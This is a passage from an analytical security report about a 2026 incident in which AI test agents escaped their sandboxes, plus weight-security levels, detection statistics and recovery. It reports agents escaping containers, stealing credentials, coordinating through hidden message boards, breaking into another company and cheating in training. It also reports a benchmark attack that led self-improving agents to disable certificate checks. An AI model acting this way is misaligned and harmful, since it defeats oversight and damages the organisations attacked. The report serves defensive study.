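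Suppose instead that both detectors read the same log. Two out of three compromises leave a trace in that log, and each detector spots nine out of ten traces, so each still catches 60% of compromises by itself. But together they miss 34%, because neither can detect the third of compromises that leave no trace, and both also miss a small share of the rest.

| What the owner has observed | Chance that the system is compromised |
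|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One detector, silent | 4.5% |
| Two detectors on the same log, both silent | 4.0% |
| Two detectors on separate records, both silent | 1.9% |
| One detector, alert | 57% |

The second detector on a shared log has bought the owner only half a percentage point. More detectors on that log can never bring the miss rate below one in three, because a third of compromises leave nothing in it to find. (The table assumes that false alarms are independent in both cases, which is generous to the shared log.)

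If an intruder can tamper with the log, one change can hide an intrusion from every detector that relies on it. OpenAI's agents came close to this on 19 July, when the secrets they read included credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used them. It now recommends several overlapping, independent controls, and expects capable models to attack those controls.

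If an owner plants *n* canaries and each has a chance *q* of being used, the chance that none is used is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once *q* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. So if the owner plants 300 canaries and none is used, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the rate of use is at most about 1%.

The calculation assumes that the canaries are independent, and the Dragos results show that this assumption can fail badly. The October intruder took everything in a few short windows and apparently nothing outside them. Three hundred canaries sent to a provider in the same hour are therefore closer to one observation than to 300. Sending one a day would be better, but 150 days without an alert would only limit the share of days with theft to about 2%, or three days in 150.

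The 3/*n* bound also covers only the rate at which secrets are used, not the rate at which they are stolen. If thieves try only one in ten of the secrets they steal, 300 untouched canaries are compatible with a theft rate of about 10%. The owner must also wait long enough for thieves to try the canaries. Thieves tested some of Dragos's keys within hours, but according to Cybernews, some links received their first or later visits months after the single request that contained them.

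### Why most alerts can be false

The opposite problem arises when compromises are rare, as they would be at a site that scans uploaded models. Even an accurate detector can then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one workload in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious workloads but wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Among 10,000 workloads, it will almost certainly flag the malicious one, along with about 100 innocent ones, so only about 1% of its alerts are real.

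Such volumes are realistic. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, describe how the software company Datadog uses language models to screen nearly 10,000 proposed code changes a week. It found malicious contributions to two of its public projects from attacks by an AI agent. If one change a week were malicious and the screening had the rates above, Datadog's staff would have to work through about 100 false alarms to find it. At half an hour each, that would take 50 hours, more than one person's working week.

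Requiring two detectors to agree before anyone gets an alert is a good remedy for false alarms if the detectors are independent. Two independent detectors with these rates would together still catch 98% of malicious workloads, and about half of their joint alerts would be real. But detectors often read the same log, and the same innocent activity often triggers both. For example, a legitimate hacking test produces unusual network traffic and runs unusual programs, so a network sensor and a host sensor will both raise an alert.

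Requiring both detectors to agree also makes attacks easier to miss, because an attack has to get past only one of them to go unnoticed. A 1% loss is tolerable, but two detectors that each catch 60% of compromises would agree on only 36% of them. Owners can avoid this by letting a single weak signal start an automatic check, and alerting a person only if the check finds something.

### From an alert to a decision

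A correct alert has no effect until someone acts on it. In Permiso's experiment, Amazon noticed the published key and warned Permiso the same day. Permiso deliberately ignored the warning, and Amazon did not restrict the key until 1 August, about five weeks after the experiment began. By SC Media's dates, the two days of heavy use came shortly after the restriction, so neither the warning nor the restriction prevented them.

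How strong an alert should be before someone stops a run depends on how much harm a missed compromise or an unnecessary pause would do. If 1% of alerts are real, stopping the run every time makes sense only when an unstopped compromise would do at least about 100 times as much damage as an unnecessary pause. Pausing a test does little harm if someone can restart it the next morning, and an agent that may be inside another company's production servers can do a lot of damage. Stopping at every alert would be unreasonable for most consumer products with thousands of alerts a day.

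OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for its most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the software detecting something, and they may end the experiment. They then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

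The rule requires somebody to justify continuing a run, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody made the case for stopping it. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, so under the rule the pause would have begun by 13:03, even if the notice and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes. The agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43 and took control of the machine underneath the package store at 15:59, so the rule would have prevented both.

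The 30-minute rule has two gaps. First, OpenAI sets it out as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Its planned escalation framework also covers security signals, but OpenAI does not say whether the same time limit will apply to them. Second, the meaning of "false" is unclear. The June responders correctly traced the scanning to an approved test, and a team in the same position could honestly call such an alert a false positive. The framework should help with this, because it requires escalation when agents try to get round a boundary or coordinate with each other without authorisation, whatever test they are taking.

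An agent can also do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first theft. Automatically blocking actions this serious would be safer than paging a person, provided that the false-alarm rate is low enough for researchers to tolerate.

Responders also need a reliable way to stop the systems involved. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything that used the family of internal research models involved in the incident. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. It is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task, and it plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

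### Reporting incidents to others

Some alerts matter most to people outside the organisation that receives them. While investigating, Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's package store. It is unclear when, and the companies did not compare such details until 20 July. If Hugging Face already had the address when OpenAI contacted it as a customer on 17 July, a routine exchange of addresses, account names and fingerprints of stolen credentials could have identified the source three days earlier, before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

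A good reporting scheme would also cover near misses, such as the agents' use of exposed Hugging Face tokens in late May. A short report at the time would have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the July break-in. But even with a duty to report, OpenAI would not have sent one unless someone there had recognised the events as an incident. The same clear triggers that responders use to decide when to pause a run would therefore also help them decide when to tell another company.

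OpenAI's planned protocol includes notifying affected parties where appropriate, so OpenAI decides when to notify them. Customers can get firmer rights through contracts, but The Legal 500 warns that contracts with AI vendors may not cover forensic cooperation, such as access to the vendor's records after an incident. Without that right, a customer may be unable to find out whether its own data was involved.

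Dragos's publication is of limited use to customers because it doesn't name the providers that lost their prompts. Network Security Magazine therefore advises anyone who has sent secrets through third-party AI hosts since July to replace all those secrets. OpenRouter has notified the customers it thinks may be affected. It is also adopting Dragos's canary tests to check where providers actually forward requests, and won't restore the 125 endpoints to its Zero Data Retention list until they pass validation.

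## Hardening model weights and research infrastructure

Detection limits the damage once an intruder is inside. Hardening means removing weaknesses and adding independent protections beforehand, so that even an undetected intruder can't reach much. How much hardening a model needs depends on who might want to steal it. Most of the discussion uses a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, drew up after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government (RAND, 2024).

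### RAND's five security levels

Each level names the strongest attacker that the defences should probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, two-step login, prompt software updates, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, outside penetration tests, responders on call day and night |
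| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies of the weights, interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, encryption while the weights are in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

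A strong defence in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a developer guards its main copy of the weights perfectly but a researcher keeps a second copy on an ordinary server, an attacker will take the second copy.

The number of layers rises so steeply because of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. In RAND's comparison, an attacker with two zero-days might get through a couple of barriers, but one with 50 can probably get through most ordinary software defences.

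OpenAI's agents fit this scale badly. They had no budget, no spies and no way to enter a building, but they started inside the network. Between 26 June and 13 July they also found at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the company's package store. A developer whose defences would stop criminals and disgruntled employees may therefore need some SL4 measures just to contain its own test agents.

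RAND's experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were the most controversial. The levels are best read as organised expert opinion, and RAND calls them a rough tool.

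The security levels also cover only the theft of weights. Many of the same measures make tampering harder, but a developer could meet SL4 and still train its model on poisoned data from the public web.

### SL5 and where the laboratories stand

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft specification written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading laboratories. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers tampering as well as theft, and it applies to research code, training inputs and model outputs as well as the weights.

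In this design, developers train and use their models on a network with no outside connections. They keep the weights in "weight enclaves" inside that network. Each enclave is at a single site and runs only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature. Agents that do AI research run their experiments outside the enclaves, on confined machines. Thiergart and colleagues leave defences aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions, although they expect these to overlap heavily with the defences against states.

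In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out an SL5 design that it says developers can build today with proven technologies. This contradicts the 2024 verdict less than it seems to, because the design is for purpose-built centres with one-way data links that run finished models, mainly for national security and emergency response. A research laboratory also has to train and modify its models, with many people working on them at once.

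*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 also requires powers that only governments have, such as running classified sites and providing counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators, and that the market doesn't reward companies for investing at this level. The SL5 Task Force is less certain. It describes its own staff vetting as the closest a private organization can feasibly get to a government clearance, and lists whether that is good enough as an open question.

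Official standards are at an early stage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. The US standards agency, NIST, has taken a step towards one with its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The law firm Wiley describes the draft in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) as an analysis of threats and gaps with some basic recommendations. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) also lists the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

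No laboratory publicly states its own security level, so the following estimates are informed guesses rather than audit results. In May 2025 a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated, in the talk *Security*, that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3.

SL3 may overstate the security of the companies' everyday systems. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that they used an Anthropic model in July to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They said this gave them access to some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. Three researchers with a commercial model are a much weaker attacker than a crime syndicate. However, RAND's levels apply to model weights, which the companies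 guard more tightly than their code, and Hacktron did not claim to have reached any weights.

### Protecting the weights in storage and in use

A developer first has to know where its weights are. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't freely copy them. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the model family involved into restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It had overlooked one version in its first shutdown.

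Stored weights are easy to encrypt, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, and an intruder who controls the machine could then read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The owner's system sends the weights to the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only in memory that the rest of the machine can't read. Before the owner's system sends anything, the chip has to prove that it is running approved software, a step called attestation.

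RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but it was not ready for production in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the machine's main processor, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights.

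Most researchers need to use the weights but not read them, so the developer can give them a narrow interface. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the last layer's output, and the other sends corrections back through the model. The security team has to examine even simple functions carefully, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight at a time.

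Two people have to approve the most sensitive actions, such as moving the weights or changing the keys that protect them. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither half works alone. A thief then needs more than one stolen account or bribed employee, and an agent that has taken over one engineer's login cannot complete these actions either. The rule can cause delays in an emergency, and it adds little protection if the second person approves everything out of habit.

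Experts disagreed on how many people should have any access to the weights. Some told RAND that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Narrow interfaces make this dispute less important, because a researcher who can only call a few reviewed functions is much less of a risk than one who can copy the weights.

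### How much protection a limit on egress gives

Model weights are unusual among valuable secrets because they are so large. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of data, and limits on outbound data transfers can slow down a thief who tries to copy it.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

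The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undiscovered for 122 days, longer than the 93 days in this example. The thief may also need less than the whole terabyte. Models often still work well after compression to 4 bits per parameter, which halves the file in this example. Many large models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which handle any given word, and RAND warns that stealing even a quarter of such a model might give the thief dangerous capabilities.

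| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model at one byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 285 years |
| A 4-bit version | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days | 36 years |

The last column uses RAND's example of a limit for a server where trusted researchers can run any code on the weights. It comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of the full model, well within RAND's suggested ceiling of 1% a year. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. The limit would have to be around 29 kilobits a second to keep even the 125-gigabyte version safe from an intruder who stays for 400 days, about as long as the longest cases Mandiant reported.

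The limit has to apply to all accounts combined. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At that rate, a single researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take the 500-gigabyte 4-bit version in ten months.

SL4 also requires the egress limit to be built into hardware, because an intruder with administrator rights can change a software setting. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic limits egress at the network level, which counts as progress towards SL4 but doesn't meet it.

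Limits this tight are much harder to apply to a public product that answers millions of customers than to a server used by 20 researchers. One megabit a second carries about 30,000 tokens of plain text per second, at roughly four characters per token, and a popular chatbot probably has to send many times that. This difference may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

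An egress limit does very little to prevent distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes and would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in nine hours. An imitation may be enough for the thief. RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on how many requests one account can make, but a thief can get around this by opening more accounts.

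Ideas are even easier to steal, and RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise. An intruder who controls the developer's computers doesn't need to take the model, because they can run it there. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers be able to detect agents that misuse computing power on a large scale, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

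### Why research systems had weaker protection

When OpenAI sells access to a model, it screens requests for dangerous hacking tasks, gives the model standing instructions to stay within bounds, and offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. None of these safeguards were in place when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Some of the gap was justified. A test of hacking ability has to let the model hack, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests would make the model look weaker than it is. But this only justifies removing the safeguards on the model. Without them, a strong barrier around the model is more important, and OpenAI had built the barrier for convenience as well as security.

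The safeguards may make a large difference. OpenAI later reran hacking tests with the instructions and software from its products, and found in preliminary experiments that attempts to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company measured this itself, after the event. The effect is still surprisingly large for changes that don't alter the model's weights, and it suggests that the agents' behaviour in July depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the test.

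Neglect also contributed. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models. Staff often modified these tools without testing whether the changes were safe. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Its models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three organisations. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that models inside the laboratories often haven't had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Outsiders rarely see these models, so they are unlikely to notice a missing safeguard.

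Company policies have been slow to cover internal models. OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards during development, even for models that won't be released, but only if a model has reached the highest capability level, "Critical", or OpenAI expects it to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that some internal models, such as variants that a small team trains for research, may never undergo the tests that would place them at that level. It proposes that companies list all their internal models, automatically screen each one, and protect any that is riskier than the best public model well enough to stop attacks by leading state agencies.

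### Containing an agent on a research machine

One barrier that might have helped in the July incident is running risky work on separate machines. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they run on. On 19 July, agents noticed a publicly known flaw in the kernel, adapted an existing attack to it, and got from the container to the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who breaks that kernel still has to break through another layer to reach the host. OpenAI now requires this kind of sandbox for its research containers. Virtual machines aren't a complete defense, because on 9 July two agents had taken control of the one around their own sandboxes.

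Credentials that expire within minutes or hours are another useful barrier because they limit the harm if an employee forgets to revoke one. They would have helped LiteLLM, which left a key valid from May to October. They are less useful against a fast intruder who is still on the machine. At Hugging Face, the agents' program collected the temporary credentials of each server it ran on, and an intruder in that position can often request new ones.

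Expiry also fails if the intruder has the signing key. Six days after agents first stole Artifactory's key, other agents running on a different model found the key material in files left in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read. Replacing the key during those six days would have made that material useless, but OpenAI didn't yet know about the theft. Keeping such keys in dedicated hardware that they can't be copied from would have been better protection.

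Network barriers need to be independent of each other and of the machines they confine. On the night of 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then went through Artifactory, which had permission to connect. On 19 July, other agents used stolen cloud credentials to create new entry points from the internet into part of OpenAI's research network, which in effect changed the boundary that was supposed to confine them. OpenAI's new design has one set of controls at the sandbox and another at the cluster, and is meant to stop workloads from changing either. The SL5 draft takes independence further by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's device can't expose the traffic.

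### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

OpenAI's August report lists its improvements under the heading "Changes made", but the company was still making many of them.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove Artifactory from the research container system | Done in July |
| Run research containers in small virtual machines | Required since 20 July |
| Lock down the weights of the models involved | Done in July, with new encryption keys under way |
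| Keep high-risk work off the internet, including by indirect routes | In force, according to OpenAI |
| Restrict other research systems to approved destinations | Under way |
| Isolate or replace the services that sandboxes can still reach | Under way |
| Add sensors on individual machines | Under way |
| Have AI agents test the defences continuously | First assessments under way, continuous testing planned |

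On 20 July OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic from the research containers. This was quick, simple and effective, but researchers cannot work that way for long. It will take longer to reopen only the connections they need without recreating the old problem.

No outsider has publicly checked these changes. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September, about a month after publishing the plan. The escape would be much more worrying if the sandbox involved already had the new protections, but it is unclear whether it did.

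In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive who recently took charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI has since announced it is planning its "next internal security sprint".

Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure by February 2026. It uses allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, along with the egress limits mentioned above. In its published roadmap, the company sets further goals for roughly the next year and promises to share some security tools with the rest of the industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the openness but argues that the roadmap also shows how much work the company still has to do.

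### Insiders

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Saudi national, then an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors have charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by NDTV, he also used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. These are allegations, and no court has convicted him. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

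If the allegations are true, limits on who can copy the weights would not have helped much, because the target was conversation. RAND's SL3 includes regular searches for unauthorised devices at the data centres that hold the weights, but a company could easily leave out a conference room at headquarters. The alleged use of the AI tool may be the more widespread problem. An assistant that can search a company's documents makes it easy for employees to find files they have permission to open but would never have come across. Companies could reduce this risk by limiting which documents the tool can search on each employee's behalf and by reviewing unusual requests.

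Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had warned about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Some who raised concerns with the leadership came away thinking that it cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Anyone with access to the main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search through that much code. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

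OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain model weights or critical details of its models.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because most of the employees' complaints concern past practice and the company describes present practice. The sources are anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms. But OpenAI doesn't deny that the main repository was widely readable, and Hacktron's researchers got into it as recently as this July. OpenAI's account also covers only "much of" the sensitive work, so some may still be in the repository.

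Insider theft is a proven risk elsewhere in the industry. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. An egress limit designed for terabytes of weights would not have stopped this theft, because documents are much smaller.

The SL5 draft deals with insiders by sorting staff into five levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Even so, a state can train someone for years before they apply for a job, and a company's background check is unlikely to uncover this. This is the strongest argument for involving governments, since they can investigate foreign contacts in ways an employer can't.

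### What hardening costs and how long it takes

Security at the upper levels makes research slower and less pleasant. In a weight enclave, researchers can't write and run code interactively, because all code has to be tested and signed first. The most protected rooms have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Outside data has to wait in a separate area for screening, which still can't reliably catch poisoned examples. An enclave's outgoing bandwidth is so limited that large transfers between sites have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

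Restricting access also changes how people work together. AI research grew out of universities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open culture because it attracts staff and helps ideas spread. Someone who can see only their own project may repeat a colleague's work or miss a flaw that an outsider would have spotted. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff which controls they would accept, partly because they are likely to resist controls that ignore their needs.

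Engineers who work on security aren't building products, and a company that hardens its systems first gives up that product work while its rivals may not. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote of AI leaders, "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure." That is one former employee's view, and the August reassignment is some evidence against it, although the reassignment came only after a very public failure.

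The time each measure takes varies enormously.

| Time needed | Measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Cutting network access, withdrawing shared credentials, blocking a vulnerable service | OpenAI did all of these within a day or two of the July alerts |
| Months | Switching to SL5 after full preparation | The SL5 Task Force aims for six months |
| Years | Secure buildings, new security features in chips, a vetted workforce | The Task Force aims to have the option ready by 2028 or 2029 |

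Most of the fast measures take something away from users, so they require a decision more than engineering. OpenAI could have withdrawn the shared Artifactory credential at any time before July. The slow measures depend on other people. Chip makers need years to add a security feature, and a laboratory can't add its requirements after the design stage. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation. RAND advises organisations that need to climb several security levels quickly to start on the slow measures immediately, while they are still finishing the lower levels.

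The schedule is tight even if everything goes to plan. The SL5 draft is mainly meant for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If the preparations finish in 2029 and a laboratory then takes six months to switch over, its most valuable models could spend a year or more behind defences not designed to stop a determined state.

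## Restoring trust after a compromise

Strong defences take years to build, so some intruders will get in before the defences are ready, and the owner will have to recover. Recovery takes more than locking the intruder out. A stolen key works until someone replaces it, a hidden account can look like any other, and a backup made during the intrusion may contain the intruder's changes. The owner also can't undo the copying of data. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but it can't take back the four private code repositories that OpenAI's agents downloaded.

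### Two returns to a rebuilt system

In OpenAI's first clean-up, responders took the compromised package store, Artifactory, offline on 5 July and had a new copy running by 01:16 the next morning. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board.

OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy at 12:56 that same day. The hacking tests didn't resume until 7 July, so the attempts probably came from agents doing other work, which would mean that pausing the tests had not stopped everything that might attack the store. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild.

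The clean-up had blocked one route to administrator access and withdrawn one shared login, but users could still do a lot in the store without logging in. Agents built their new message board out of directory names, which they could create without a login. On 9 July they also got the store to issue anonymous access tokens valid for a year, apparently by using its web interface instead of the blocked route. They failed to turn this access into administrator rights, but a token valid for a year will still work after most clean-ups unless someone revokes it.

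The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July had found the signing key that earlier agents left behind, along with the means to decrypt it and working code for forging credentials, so they didn't need a new flaw in the login system. According to Axios, the model behind this second return was a different one from the same family as Astra, running in a separate test. Stopping the model that stole the key would not have been enough to prevent this.

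The second clean-up went much further. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six of the agents' containers. They wiped the machines they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. They also had to remove credentials and attack code that agents had stored in someone else's account at an outside hosting company.

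Most of the 311 repositories and 22 accounts probably dated from the two weeks after the first clean-up, rather than having been overlooked by it, since the rebuild had wiped the old message board. The mistake in the first clean-up was treating the store as the whole problem. The store was replaced, but its anonymous functions were left switched on and its internet connection open, and OpenAI then restarted the same kind of test.

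The search for traces may also have been incomplete. OpenAI's report mentions one unauthorised account found on 5 July, although its timeline lists two that agents had created on 26 June. On 19 July, some of the agents' containers and disks disappeared 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, presumably because the agents had cleaned them up. Rebuilding has a big advantage over deleting only what responders find, because it makes a missed account harmless as long as nobody copies the old list of accounts into the new system.

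A backup is safe to restore only if it predates the intrusion. Agents wrote their first known file to the package store on 20 April, so on 5 July a safe backup would have been at least 76 days old. That matters little for a package store, which the owner can refill from the original suppliers, but losing 76 days of research would be serious. Restoring a backup also doesn't protect secrets, because even an old one may contain keys that the intruder has since read. OpenAI's report doesn't say whether the company replaced all 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July.

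### Models trained in a compromised environment

Rebuilding the machines doesn't change a model that learned on them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model got a high score by breaking into something, training makes further break-ins more likely. The main model in the July attack was one of several that OpenAI began training this way in May and June, while the first message board was in use.

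In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. The training thus rewarded the model for taking over a machine to get around a missing feature, with no outsider involved and nothing stolen.

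OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that cheating had also risen, along with probing and data-sharing between agents. The overall rate of unauthorised messages had stayed roughly level.

It is hard to tell how much of this the compromise caused. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model trained in a clean environment, and some of the increase may have come from the model becoming more capable. OpenAI believes the messaging habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. If so, a secure environment might have reduced the habit without preventing it. OODA Loop's *What Happened* is harsher, saying that models in training shared ways to cheat and "were trained on that basis". The evidence supports that description, but the size of the effect is unknown.

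On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. Stopping the derivatives makes sense because a model trained from existing weights starts with the old model's behaviors. Trying to train those behaviors away would have been riskier, since it might only have hidden them, as happened with Anthropic's backdoored models. Keeping the weights in locked storage also preserves evidence for any later investigation of the cause.

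But a model can influence others without sharing its weights, for example by writing their training data or scoring their answers. OpenAI plans to filter generated data more strictly and to test models that help train others. It doesn't say whether it traced what other models had already learned from the locked-away ones. It also kept developing Astra, even though a model from that family had used the leftover key. OpenAI points out that the two models had different post-training, which is a reasonable defence if the bad behaviour came from that stage.

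A model's equivalent of a clean backup is a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the exposure. Restoring models that began reinforcement learning in May or June probably means going back to the start of that stage and repeating it in a repaired environment.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers have known about a version of this problem for decades. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a computer can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that he had altered in two ways. It added a secret way in when it compiled the login program, and it copied both alterations into the new version when it compiled itself.

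Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the existing compiler would put the alterations back. He also tampered with the tool people would have used to inspect the finished program. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

A common check is to have a compiler compile itself repeatedly and see whether the results match. A tampered compiler can pass because it reproduces its tampering each time. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) showed how a second compiler can expose the tampering. In the simplest case, the owner has a suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s*, and an unrelated compiler *T*.

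First, the owner compiles *s* with *T*. The result contains different instructions from *A*, because *T* translates differently, but it should do what the source code describes. The owner then uses this new compiler to compile *s* again. If *A* is honest, the second result should match it exactly, because both come from compiling the same source with a compiler that follows that source. If *c*(*s*, *b*) is the result of compiling source *s* with compiler *b*, the test is:

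*A* = *c*(*s*, *c*(*s*, *T*))

If *A* adds something that isn't in the source, the two files will differ. *T* can be slow or lack features, as long as it compiles *s* correctly. To escape detection, an attacker would have to tamper with *A* and every compiler used for the check. The compilation also has to be repeatable, or the files could differ even without tampering.

Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and one that had been deliberately corrupted. As with a reproducible build, a match proves only that the program corresponds to its source code, which may itself be malicious.

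Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson's compiler. Wheeler writes that the Bell Labs group Thompson tried it on never detected it. But thaliaarchi writes in *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes that draws on forum posts, that someone noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. This source is weak, but the story is plausible. If it is true, a small mistake in the self-copying exposed the attack.

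### Models that build other models

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested a version of Thompson's attack on coding agents that improve themselves. These agents attempt benchmark tasks, then use the results to rewrite their own tools or instructions. The attacker controls only the benchmark. The tasks involved fetching web pages from servers with untrusted security certificates, so an agent could pass only by switching off the certificate check that stops attackers from impersonating websites.

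On two unmodified systems, the attack worked in all five runs. The agents gave themselves instructions to switch off the certificate check, then switched it off in all 30 solutions to ordinary tasks where the certificates were valid. Agents that had improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark never switched it off. The attack failed on a third system until the researchers changed a prompt that had discouraged task-specific improvements. Even then, it worked with only one of three models.

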